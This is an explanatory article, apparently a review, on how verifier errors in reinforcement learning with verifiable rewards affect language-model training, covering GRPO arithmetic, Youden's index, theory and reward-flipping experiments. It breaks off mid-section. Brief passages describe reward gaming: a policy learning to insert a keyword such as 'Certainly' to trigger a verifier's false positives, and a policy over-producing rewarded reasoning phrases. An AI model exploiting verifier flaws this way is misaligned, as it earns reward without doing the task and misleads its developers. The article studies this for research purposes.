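# Weak verifiers and reward noise: when checking a model's answers makes its training worse

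## How a verifier's verdict becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own answers. The model attempts a question several times, an automatic check marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes attempts like the ones marked right more likely. The term comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the paper on a family of openly released language models. For grade-school word problems, its check was a program that compared the last number in the model's answer with the answer key. Most open reasoning models now rely on some version of RLVR, partly because the reward takes little compute and needs no human grader.

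The policy is the model being trained, a rollout is one complete answer sampled from it, and the verifier is the program or second model that accepts or rejects each rollout.

Verifiers make mistakes. A checker that compares strings may reject "1/2" because the answer key has "0.5". A test suite may pass a program that fails on an untested case, and a language model acting as judge may approve an answer that is just a colon. Training treats these wrong verdicts the same way as correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the problem. Some conclude that an imperfect verifier is good enough and others that noisy data is destructive, but much of this apparent conflict comes from differences in how the verdict enters the training, what kind of mistake the verifier makes, and what the researchers compare the result with.

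### One question, eight rollouts

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trains models on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which equals 79.637. One round of RLVR on this problem has four steps, which *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) lists as sampling, scoring, normalization and update.

In the sampling step, the policy generates a group of rollouts, here eight, which differ because its words are sampled partly at random. Suppose two reach the correct answer, 79.637, and six reach wrong answers. The verifier gives each rollout a reward of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. A perfect verifier would return two 1s and six 0s.

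Normalization turns these rewards into advantages. An advantage expresses how much better or worse a rollout did than the others in its group. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, computes the advantage of rollout *i* as

A*ᵢ* = (r*ᵢ* − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r*ᵢ* is the reward of that rollout, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. In the example the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433. Each correct rollout therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each incorrect one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

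The update changes the policy's parameters to make rollouts with positive advantages more probable and rollouts with negative advantages less probable. Larger advantages have a stronger effect. Every word of a rollout carries the same advantage, so if a rollout contains a mistake but still reaches the right number, the mistake is reinforced too. Usually, clipping limits how much a single step can change the probabilities, and a penalty on the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) keeps the policy close to a reference model, usually the one it started from. The procedure then repeats with other questions.

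Now let the verifier make one mistake and accept one of the six incorrect rollouts.

| | Perfect verifier | One incorrect rollout accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Standard deviation | 0.433 | 0.484 |
| Advantage of the two correct rollouts | +1.73 | +1.29 |
| Advantage of the wrongly accepted rollout | −0.58 | +1.29 |
| Advantage of the other five incorrect rollouts | −0.58 | −0.77 |

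The one bad verdict changes the training signal for all eight rollouts. Training now reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the right ones, and reinforces the right ones less than before.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes some of the verifier's mistakes count more than others. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, the standard deviation is small when nearly all answers to a question are right or nearly all are wrong, which makes the advantages large. Suppose the question is too hard for the policy, all eight rollouts are wrong, and the verifier accepts one of them. That rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight with rewards of 0 and 1. Dr. GRPO, a later variant, leaves out the division. If the verifier gives all eight rollouts the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from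 the question.

### Reward, filter or vote

In the example, the verdict itself is the reward, so training makes accepted rollouts more likely and rejected ones less likely. If the verifier wrongly rejects a correct answer, training discourages that answer.

A verifier can also filter training data that the model writes. *DeepSeekMath* describes one such method, rejection sampling fine-tuning. The model samples answers to a set of questions, a check discards those with a wrong final answer, and the model then trains to imitate the rest. Wrongly accepting an answer does more damage than wrongly rejecting one, because the model learns to imitate a faulty solution word by word, whereas a wrong rejection only removes an example.

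The remaining use is less direct and concerns questions that have no answer key. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on such questions. They sampled 64 rollouts per question from the policy, took the most frequent final answer as correct, and assigned a reward of 1 to rollouts with that answer and 0 to the others. An answer treated as correct without confirmation from a key is called a pseudo-label. The procedure is called majority-vote training, and it uses no verifier. Its weakness is that when the most frequent answer is wrong, training makes it even more frequent.

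*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) adds a verifier to this vote. A language model rewrites the calculations in each rollout as a short Python program, an interpreter runs the program, and the verifier accepts the rollout if the program's output matches the rollout's answer. An accepted rollout then counts for more than one vote. In this kind of verifier-weighted voting, a rollout earns 1 if its answer wins and 0 if it loses, whether or not the verifier accepted it. A mistaken verdict therefore affects rewards only if it changes the winner, in which case it reverses the reward of every rollout that gave either the old winning answer or the new one.

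### Counting a verifier's mistakes

A verifier produces a false positive when it accepts an incorrect rollout and a false negative when it rejects a correct one. To measure how often each error happens, researchers need rollouts whose correctness they already know.

Liao and colleagues made such a count for their own verifier, on rollouts from a small mathematics model. Of all its verdicts, 73.2% were right. It accepted 51.5% of the correct rollouts, and of the rollouts it accepted only 25.0% were correct. Taken together, these figures imply that about 13 rollouts in 100 were correct. In whole numbers the count looks like this:

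| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rollouts | 7 | 6 (false negatives) | 13 |
| Incorrect rollouts | 21 (false positives) | 66 | 87 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct rollouts that the verifier accepts: 7 of 13, or 54%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect rollouts that it accepts: 21 of 87, or 24%. The difference between them is Youden's index, a statistic from medical testing that goes by the letter J:

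J = TPR − FPR = 0.54 − 0.24 = 0.30

J is 1 for a verifier that never makes mistakes, 0 for one that accepts correct and incorrect rollouts equally often, such as a coin toss, and negative for one that accepts incorrect rollouts more often than correct ones. A verifier is weak if its verdicts only slightly separate correct from incorrect rollouts, so its J is only a little above 0. Rad and colleagues built their theory of noisy RLVR around this index because its sign determines which way training moves when errors are random.

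Precision is the share of accepted rollouts that are correct, here 7 of 28, or 25%. An accepted rollout is still about twice as likely to be correct as one picked at random. Precision depends on the policy as well as the verifier. If the policy improves until 50 rollouts in 100 are correct, while the TPR and FPR stay the same, the verifier accepts about 27 correct rollouts and 12 incorrect ones, and precision rises to 69%.

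Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is more misleading. The verifier in the table is right 73 times in 100, but a program that rejects everything is right 87 times in 100, since it is wrong only on the 13 correct rollouts. The program's TPR and FPR are both 0, so its J is 0. Used as a reward, it would give the policy no training signal, because every rollout in every group would score the same.

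Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, make the same case against using accuracy to assess the models that developers use as judges in evaluations. In one of their examples, 8.3% of 1,000 responses broke a rule. The judge with 90% accuracy had a J of 0.49, while a judge with 85% accuracy had a J of 0.61 and was better at telling responses that broke the rule from those that didn't. They argue for J because it measures how much of a real difference remains after judging. The same arithmetic applies to training. If the share of correct rollouts rises from 13% to 23%, and TPR and FPR stay as they are in the table, the share that the verifier accepts rises only from 28% to 31%, so the reward curve shows three points of a ten-point improvement.

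J combines two rates into one number, so different verifiers can have the same J. A verifier that accepts 30% of correct rollouts and no incorrect ones has a J of 0.30, as does one that accepts every correct rollout and 70% of incorrect ones.

### Random and systematic errors

Such counts also leave out what the mistakes have in common. Egashira and colleagues separate random errors, which depend only on whether the rollout is correct, from systematic errors, which depend on some property of the question or the rollout. They create random errors by flipping verdicts at random, so an incorrect rollout might have a 20% chance of being accepted regardless of its content. To create systematic errors, they make the verifier accept any rollout that contains a certain word, such as "Certainly".

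The distinction matters because the policy changes during training. When the verifier accepts a random 20% of incorrect rollouts, the policy can't improve their chances by changing its wording, so the TPR and FPR stay constant. With the keyword, if the policy sometimes opens an answer with "Certainly", those rollouts earn a reward, so the policy uses the word more often and the FPR rises. A J measured before training then no longer describes the verifier's performance later in training.

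A triggerable false positive is a systematic false positive that the policy can learn to produce in this way. Many systematic errors are not triggerable. For example, a wrong entry in an answer key affects one question, and nothing the policy learns can spread the error to other questions.

Reinforcement learning researchers studied faulty rewards before anyone trained language models this way. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proved that no learning method is reliable without some assumption about how the observed reward differs from the true one. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) showed how to correct for random reward reversals at known rates, using a formula that divides by the quantity now called J.

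### Three baselines for "worse"

Researchers judge a training run by its true reward, the reward a perfect verifier would have given. When they report that verifier errors made training worse, they mean that the true reward fell short of one of three baselines, depending on the study.

Many studies compare training under a weak verifier with training under a perfect one, which shows how much a better verifier would help. Egashira and colleagues judge their runs this way. Gupta and Joshi describe another such comparison, in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. With correct rewards it reached 75.85%, almost four points higher.

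Comparing a verifier with training that uses none shows whether the verifier is worth having. Liao and colleagues use majority-vote training as their baseline. When they used a very small verifier with hardly any coding ability, its verdicts made the pseudo-labels less stable than they were under a plain vote. A policy can still improve when its verifier does worse than the baseline, because majority-vote training alone can bring large gains. Zuo and colleagues used it to raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems.

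The last baseline is the model before training. A run that ends below it is clearly harmful, because skipping the training would have given a better model. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than it was at the start, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Those thresholds are overall accuracies, so they may not apply to a policy that gets a different share of its answers right.

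## What theory predicts when errors are random

When a verifier's errors are random, the sign of J determines whether RLVR improves a policy or makes it worse. Rad and colleagues derived this result for an idealized form of GRPO with very large groups and very small updates. As training proceeds, they track p, the probability that a rollout on a single question is incorrect. Training succeeds if p falls to 0.

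### How J sets the direction

The derivation starts from the reward that an average rollout earns. A share 1 − p of the rollouts is correct, and the verifier accepts those at the TPR. It accepts the remaining share p at the FPR. The expected reward is therefore

q = (1 − p) · TPR + p · FPR = TPR − J · p

Because every reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(q(1 − q)).

GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. A correct rollout earns TPR on average, which is J · p more than q. An incorrect one earns FPR, which is J · (1 − p) less than q. After the division, the average advantages are

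correct rollout: +J · p / σ

incorrect rollout: −J · (1 − p) / σ

and the gap between them is J / σ.

In the earlier example, two of eight rollouts were correct, so p is 0.75. A perfect verifier gives correct rollouts an advantage of +1.73 and incorrect ones −0.58, a gap of 2.31. A verifier that wrongly rejects 20% of correct rollouts and wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect ones has a TPR of 0.8, an FPR of 0.3 and a J of 0.5. This 80/30 verifier gives correct rollouts an average advantage of +0.76 and incorrect ones −0.25, a gap of 1.01. Training still pushes the policy in the right direction, but less than half as hard.

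It remains to work out how quickly this gap changes p. Rad and colleagues express p through a logit z, a number that training can move freely up or down, with p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). A rollout is incorrect with probability p, and its advantage then moves z in proportion to 1 − p. It is correct with probability 1 − p, and its advantage then moves z the opposite way in proportion to p. On average, z falls at each step by η · p(1 − p) · J / σ, where η is the learning rate. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, which brings in the same factor again:

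dp/dt = −η · (J / σ) · [p(1 − p)]²

Here t counts training steps. Apart from J, no quantity on the right can change the sign, so J alone fixes the direction:

- If J is above 0, p falls toward 0, even if the verifier is only slightly better than a coin toss.
- If J is 0, the average change is zero. The policy still drifts a little, because each group is a random sample of its answers, but the drift has no direction.
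- If J is below 0, p rises toward 1. The policy unlearns what it knew, and extra computation makes the result worse. Swapping the verdicts, so that "accept" means "reject", would turn such a verifier into a useful one.

A policy that never answers the question correctly is an exception. When p is exactly 1, the right-hand side is zero for any J, because there are no correct rollouts to reinforce.

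Real policies can be right or wrong in many ways, so Rad and colleagues also group rollouts into recurring lines of reasoning. This adds a positive factor to the equation, which affects the speed of learning but not its direction. They also predict that when J is positive, the policy becomes more accurate but less varied. The correct approach that starts out most common crowds out the other correct ones, while the incorrect rollouts spread evenly over the wrong approaches.

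Two other papers support the result. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, independently found that random errors multiply the learning signal by 1 − FPR − FNR, where FNR is the false negative rate. This factor equals J, since the TPR is 1 − FNR. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO with rewards of 0 and 1 maximizes an increasing function of the probability of earning a 1. That is the probability of being correct if the verifier is perfect, but with an imperfect verifier it is TPR − J · p, which goes up as p goes down only if J is positive.

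### Whether noise changes only the speed

Rad and colleagues sum up the case of positive J as "rate, not fate": noisy training reaches the same end point as clean training, only later. They estimate that a verifier with a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps. Their own equation gives a factor of two only when about half of the rollouts are wrong. At a given p, the speed of noisy training relative to clean training is

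J · √(p(1 − p)) / √(q(1 − q))

The table below shows this calculation for the 80/30 verifier. The last column averages over all possible groups of eight instead of assuming very large groups.

| Incorrect rollouts (p) | Relative speed, very large groups | Relative speed, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| 1% | 0.12 | 0.40 |

The slowdown grows as the error rate falls because advantages are divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. When only 1% of rollouts are wrong, the standard deviation under a perfect verifier is tiny, so the rare reward of 0 produces a very large negative advantage. The 80/30 verifier also rejects a fifth of the correct rollouts, which keeps the standard deviation near 0.4 and makes the negative advantage for a wrong rollout much smaller. In very large groups, cutting the error from 50% to 10% takes 2.3 times as many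 steps with the 80/30 verifier as with a perfect one, and cutting it from 10% to 1% takes 5.4 times as many.

In the long run, the error under a perfect verifier shrinks in proportion to 1/t². Any false negatives change this to 1/t, so ten times as much training cuts the remaining error to a tenth instead of a hundredth. False positives alone don't have this effect, because hardly any incorrect rollouts remain by then. They slow learning at the start of training on a hard question. When 99% of rollouts are wrong, the 80/30 verifier's false positives far outnumber the correct answers it accepts, and learning is 0.11 times as fast as with a perfect verifier.

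Noise slows training less when groups are small. In a group of eight, no advantage can exceed 2.65 in size, so a rare mistake can't be magnified very much even with a perfect verifier, and there is less magnification for noise to reduce. The formula in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* can be used to calculate the average for any group size, and it gives the last column of the table. Between 50% and 1% errors, noisy training in groups of eight needs 2 to 2.5 times as many steps as clean training, so the estimate by Rad and colleagues is close for groups of that size. The 1/t² law also fails in small groups, because clean training slows to 1/t as well once mistakes become rarer than about one per group.

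The mix of errors also matters. Two of the verifiers described earlier have a J of 0.30, but one is strict (TPR 0.3, FPR 0) and the other is lenient (TPR 1, FPR 0.7). On a hard question, where 90% of rollouts are wrong, the equation predicts that the policy learns 2.6 times as fast from the strict verifier. The lenient verifier has the same advantage on an easy question, where 10% are wrong. In groups of eight, the factor is only about 1.3, because on the hard question the strict verifier rejects all eight rollouts in 78% of groups and the policy learns nothing from them.

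### How lost speed becomes lost accuracy

Real training runs have a fixed budget, so a slower run ends with a worse policy. Suppose half of the rollouts on a question are wrong at first. In the time clean training takes to reduce the error to 10%, training with the 80/30 verifier reduces it to between 21% and 23%, depending on the group size. Rad and colleagues stopped their runs after 1,410 steps and say they can't tell whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up.

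With a KL penalty, the noisy run never catches up with the noise-free one. Training settles where the penalty's pull toward the starting model balances the push from the rewards. Noise weakens that push, so the noisy run settles closer to the starting model. Rad and colleagues show that with any penalty there is exactly one such balance point. It is better than the starting model if J is positive, the same if J is 0, and worse if J is negative. When J is negative, the penalty stops the policy from collapsing completely.

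El Mansouri and colleagues proved that with a fixed KL penalty and a positive J, noise always makes the final accuracy lower than it would be without noise, however long training runs, but the policy still ends up better than it started. "Rate, not fate" therefore holds only for training without a KL penalty.

The size of the loss depends on the strength of the penalty. In the model that El Mansouri and colleagues use, each round of training finds the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty, and the accuracy a after the round is

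a = 1 / (1 + ((1 − a₀) / a₀) · e^(−J / (βσ)))

where a₀ is the accuracy of the starting model, β is the weight of the penalty, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the previous round. For a model that starts at 25% with a very strong penalty of β = 2, repeating this step leads to 48% with a perfect verifier and 35% with the 80/30 verifier. With β = 0.1, both end above 99.9%. A weak penalty costs little in theory, and the limited budget is then the more likely reason for a noisy run to fall short.

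### Why equal error rates can teach differently

In the derivation above, the verifier makes a separate random decision about each rollout. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) worked out what happens when all rollouts in a group share one random decision.

In their simplest version, the verifier either judges a group correctly or reverses every verdict in it. Reversing a group leaves its standard deviation unchanged, so each advantage keeps its size but changes sign. If reversals happen with probability e, the average advantage is (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e times the clean advantage. The TPR here is 1 − e and the FPR is e, so 1 − 2e is again J.

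A second version makes two independent decisions per group. With probability FNR, the verifier rejects all the correct rollouts in the group, and with probability FPR it accepts all the incorrect ones. There are three possible outcomes:

- Neither error happens, and the advantages stay as they were. The probability is (1 − FNR)(1 − FPR).
- Both errors happen, and every advantage changes its sign. The probability is FNR · FPR.
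- Only one error happens, so all rollouts get the same reward and every advantage is erased. The probability is FNR + FPR − 2 · FNR · FPR.

The average is again J times the clean advantage. For a verifier that makes both kinds of error 25% of the time, which gives a J of 0.5, the three ways of making errors compare as follows:

| How the errors arise | Advantages kept | Reversed | Erased | Average learning signal |
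|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decision per group | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0.5 times the clean signal |
| Two decisions per group | 56% | 6% | 38% | 0.5 times the clean signal |
| A separate decision per rollout | varies within the group | varies | varies | at most 0.5 times the clean signal |

An audit that counts only false positives and false negatives would find no difference between these verifiers, but they affect training differently. With shared errors, the average signal is J times the clean one at every stage of training, so the slowdown doesn't get worse as the policy improves. Separate errors mix up the ranking inside the group. They also raise the standard deviation when most rollouts are right or most are wrong, which slows the last stretch of training. The two shared versions have the same average signal, but the signal from two decisions varies only half as much around it.

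Swapping the FNR and the FPR in the two-decision version leaves all three probabilities unchanged. Plesner and colleagues point out that an experiment that injects errors this way therefore can't show whether false positives or false negatives do more harm.

The calculation assumes that the verifier's errors are independent each time a question comes up. A wrong entry in an answer key violates this assumption because it causes the same error every time. On that question, the verifier rejects every correct rollout and accepts rollouts that match the wrong entry, so J is always negative. A verifier can therefore have a high J on average and still train the policy to give wrong answers to particular questions.

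### When the verdict filters data

If the verdict decides which answers enter a training set, the quantity to watch is precision. Before filtering, the share of correct rollouts is 1 − p. After filtering, it is

precision = (1 − p) · TPR / ((1 − p) · TPR + p · FPR)

The denominator is q, the overall acceptance rate. If the policy is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, precision is higher than 1 − p exactly when the TPR is higher than q. Since q = TPR − J · p, this happens exactly when J is positive. Filtering leaves the share of correct answers unchanged when J is 0 and lowers it when J is negative.

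J gives the direction of the change, but the size of the change depends on the ratio of TPR to FPR. Filtering multiplies the odds that a rollout is correct by this ratio. If a policy is right half of the time, the strict verifier from the earlier pair with a J of 0.30 keeps only correct rollouts, though it discards 70% of the correct rollouts. The lenient one has a ratio of 1.43 and raises the share of correct rollouts only from 50% to 59%. When rollouts take little compute to produce, the strict verifier is the better filter.

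If errors are random and the model learns to reproduce exactly the data that passed the filter, the gains accumulate over repeated rounds. The verifier that Liao and colleagues measured has a ratio of 2.2. At that ratio, the share of correct answers would rise from 13% to 25% after one round of filtering, 43% after two, and 62% after three.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, asked a harder question: how good must the filtered data be for a new model to learn the truth from it? Model collapse is the decline in quality that researchers have seen when models train on the output of other models. The theory covers a simple classifier with two possible labels. Another model supplies the training labels, a share p of them is wrong, and a verifier decides which examples to keep. With unlimited data, the new classifier becomes perfectly accurate if p is below

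p\* = 1 / (1 + FPR / TPR)

and learns the exact opposite of the truth if p is above it. At this breakdown point, precision is exactly one half. Below it most of the accepted labels are right, and with unlimited data the majority wins. Without a verifier the breakdown point is 0.5. A positive J always raises it, and a perfect verifier raises it to 1.

The verifier of Liao and colleagues has a breakdown point of 0.69, but 87% of the rollouts were wrong. The verifier improves the data without making most of it correct, which would not be enough in a two-label problem. The requirement may be looser for open-ended questions, because wrong answers can differ from one another instead of all supporting the same alternative.

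Feng and colleagues tested the theory on a small model that predicts the eigenvalues of matrices. They trained a first model on 200,000 examples, used it to generate up to 10 million more, and trained a new model from scratch on the ones that a verifier accepted. The verifier accepted every answer within 1% of the truth and a chosen fraction of the others. Without verification, the new model was worse than the first even when trained on 10 million examples. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model overtook the first at a breakdown point of about 0.65, where the verifier accepts 54% of the incorrect answers and has a J of 0.46. Any positive J improves on unfiltered data, but the verifier here had to be much better than that for the new model to beat the first.

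A second test, on news summaries, shows that a verifier's quality depends on whose output it judges. Llama-2 wrote the summaries, and a fine-tuned Llama-3 selected the ones it could best predict. Training on this selection worked about as well as training on a random one. When Llama-2 selected from its own summaries, the model trained on them did better than the original. The measured breakdown points correctly predicted that Llama-2 would be the better verifier, even though Llama-3 wrote better summaries.

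### The assumptions behind these results

The speed calculations assume small steps. Rad and colleagues show that clipping has almost no effect if each step is small enough. Plesner and colleagues show that with larger steps the average signal is no longer J times the clean one. They also note that Adam, a widely used optimizer, rescales each update according to the size of recent gradients, so halving the signal doesn't necessarily halve the speed. The relative speeds in the table describe the strength of the learning signal, and an actual run may slow down by more or less than they suggest.

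The equation for p also treats each question separately. In a real network, all questions share the same parameters, so what the policy learns on questions with a positive J may help it on questions where the verifier misleads it, and what it learns on those may hurt it elsewhere.

The theory also assumes that the error rates stay constant. If they change, the equation still gives the direction of learning at each moment, because that depends only on the current J. But if the FPR rises above the TPR partway through training, as it can when the policy learns to trigger false positives, the policy starts to unlearn from that point on.

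The strongest assumption is that errors do not depend on an answer's content. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of the theory of Feng and colleagues, which treats errors in generated data as noisy labels and ignores how a model produces them. They instead study a verifier with a consistent bias. In their model, the task is to estimate the parameters of a linear relationship, and the verifier accepts data points that fit its own slightly wrong estimate well enough.

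When the verifier is biased, the first rounds of filtering and retraining can help, because removing outliers makes the model's estimate more stable. Over many rounds, however, the model converges to the verifier's estimate, including its error. A model that started closer to the truth than the verifier therefore ends up worse than before training. Yi and colleagues found that making the verifier stricter changes how fast the model converges but not the estimate it reaches. If the verifier's errors are random instead, repeated filtering leads to the truth whenever J is positive.

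## Experiments that flip rewards or corrupt the answer key

To test these predictions, researchers take a verifier they trust and corrupt its verdicts at a known rate, either by flipping rewards at random or by putting wrong answers into the answer key. They then score the trained policy with the original verifier.

### Flipping rewards one rollout at a time

Rad and colleagues tested their theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python programming problems with unit tests. They used GRPO with groups of eight and no KL penalty. They decided at random, separately for each rollout, whether to corrupt its verdict. They ran each setting five times and measured the share of 594 held-out problems that the model solved on its first attempt, which was about 12.8% before training.

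| J | FPR | FNR | Solved after training | Change from the untrained model | Gap to training with a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 | – |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 | −4.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 | −6.2 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 | −7.4 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% | −12.6 | −20.6 |

The direction of change matches the sign of J in every row, but the size of the change in the last row fits the equation less well. A J of −0.1 is barely worse than a coin toss, so the equation predicts a slow decline, yet the policy lost nearly all its ability. Rad and colleagues suspect that a failing policy writes longer answers, which then hit the length limit. Their training software gives such answers a reward of 0 whether or not they were heading toward a correct solution, and these extra false negatives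 push J down further.

The two rows with a J of 0.3 show that false positives do more harm than false negatives here. Rad and colleagues connect this to the speed of learning late in training, but their formula for that stage predicts faster learning with the verifier that has no false negatives, and that verifier gave worse results. The early stage of training explains the difference better. The policy got about 87% of its answers wrong at the start, and on hard questions the theory predicts faster learning from a strict verifier than from a lenient one.

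*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, reports the opposite order. When Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters were trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy fell faster with false negatives than with false positives. Task difficulty may explain the disagreement, since the theory also predicts that false negatives do more harm once most rollouts are correct, but neither experiment varied difficulty to test this.

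In the same paper, the researchers tested whether more computation can make up for a noisy verifier, as "rate, not fate" implies, by increasing the number of rollouts per question. The gap to training with clean rewards remained, and each further increase helped less. This suggests that larger groups can't make up for a poor verifier, but it is weaker evidence against the theory, which is about the number of training steps. In theory, larger groups also help clean training more than noisy training. A direct test would be to train the policy with noisy rewards for much longer, until it stopped improving.

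According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, El Mansouri and colleagues also flipped rewards independently, and their models scored 0.2 to 30.7 points lower than with clean training, depending on the model. The training setup may explain part of that range. The runs used a KL penalty, which in theory makes the loss from noise permanent, and omitted clipping. When the researchers restored clipping in a short additional test, the noisy run improved by about 6 points.

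### Flipping whole questions

The best-known evidence that RLVR tolerates noise comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. In their experiment, mentioned earlier, reversing 40% of the rewards lowered Qwen2.5-7B's MATH-500 score by less than four points. They trained the model on 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO, an older algorithm that estimates the expected reward with a second network instead of a group average. Each flip reversed the rewards of all four rollouts for a question.

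They raised the flip rate in steps of ten percentage points. Up to 30%, the final score on MATH-500 was about the same as without noise. At 50%, where J is 0, training collapsed. Scores on two harder tests fluctuated so much that the best score at a 20% flip rate was higher than the best without noise.

Lv and colleagues suggest that a rollout with a wrong answer often contains sound reasoning, so rewarding it still teaches the model something useful. To test this, they stopped checking answers and gave a small reward for each of 40 phrases, such as "we know that" or "first, I need to", with a penalty for repetition. The policy peaked at 70.21% on MATH-500, then got worse because it kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space for an answer.

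This result supports their explanation, but it also makes the 40% experiment less impressive. A reward that ignores correctness raised the policy from about 5% to 70%, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on the verifier. Checking answers added another 5.6 points, and reversing 40% of the rewards lowered the score by 3.8 points. The noise therefore removed about two thirds of what the verifier contributed, though this fraction is only a rough estimate because it is based on peak scores.

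Tolerance for reward noise also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-3B tolerated it about as well as the larger Qwen model, but Llama-3.1-8B did not. Llama was weaker even with clean rewards, and Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed. J is still 0.4 at that rate, so the theory predicts slower learning but no collapse.

Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions because they expected flips of single rollouts to do little harm beyond slowing training. Plesner and colleagues compared the two and found the reverse. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 basic Python exercises from the MBPP dataset, with 16 rollouts per exercise. Each exercise has three unit tests, and the reward is the share of tests the program passes. They reversed 10% of the test results in four ways, so J was 0.8 each time. They repeated the comparison with GLM4 9B, a model from another family.

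| What one random draw reverses | Final score, Qwen3 8B | Final score, GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean training) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All test results for all rollouts in the group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test for all rollouts in the group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests for one rollout | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test for one rollout | 0.852 | 0.864 |

The untrained models scored 0.487 and 0.609, and they improved by a large margin in every noisy run. Errors shared by the whole group lowered scores by at most 1.5 points relative to clean training, while errors in single rollouts lowered them by 2 to 5 points. This agrees with the theory, in which separate errors scramble the ranking within a group. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, though, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

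Plesner and colleagues looked more closely at the mildest kind of noise, which reverses the whole group. They trained Qwen3 8B three to six times at each noise rate and averaged two evaluations near the end of training.

| Groups reversed | J | Score | Difference from clean training, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.890 | – | – |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
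| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

At noise rates up to 20%, the average loss is under one point, but the intervals are also compatible with a loss of about three points. They cover only the variation between training runs, all judged on the same 90 exercises, so they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of exercises. At 50% noise, the runs differed so widely that the interval includes impossible values.

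In the runs at 50%, the policy improved even though the verdicts contained no information. Scores peaked at 0.599 on average, well above the untrained model's score, and later declined. The noise never changed the −0.25 penalty for a rollout without a proper code block, so the policy could still learn to finish its answers and format them correctly, which it often failed to do at first.

Summaries of an earlier version of this paper still credit it with showing that a verifier's precision matters more than its recall (another name for the TPR). According to the September 2026 version, the data do not establish this. The claim relied partly on 25 runs with different mixtures of false positives and false negatives, but the researchers injected these errors in a way that makes two runs equivalent if their FPR and FNR are swapped. The scores of such runs still differed. With an FPR of 0.50 and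 an FNR of 0.05, the best score was 0.878, and with the rates swapped it was 0.896, which seems to favor precision. With an FPR of 0.50 and an FNR of 0.15, it was 0.886, and with the rates swapped it was 0.860, which seems to favor recall. Differences of two or three points between single runs are therefore not evidence that either precision or recall matters more.

### Wrong answers in the key

A wrong entry in an answer key differs from a randomly flipped reward because the verifier applies it consistently. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) object to the random flips in Lv and colleagues' experiments because real rule-based verifiers don't flip rewards at random.

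Zhu and Kang began their own study with a dataset from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025). Its answer key consisted of supposedly wrong answers collected from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics. Training on these labels brought the model within 5 points of the result from training on correct labels. Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of the supposedly wrong labels and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the software had failed to recognize the same answer in a different format.

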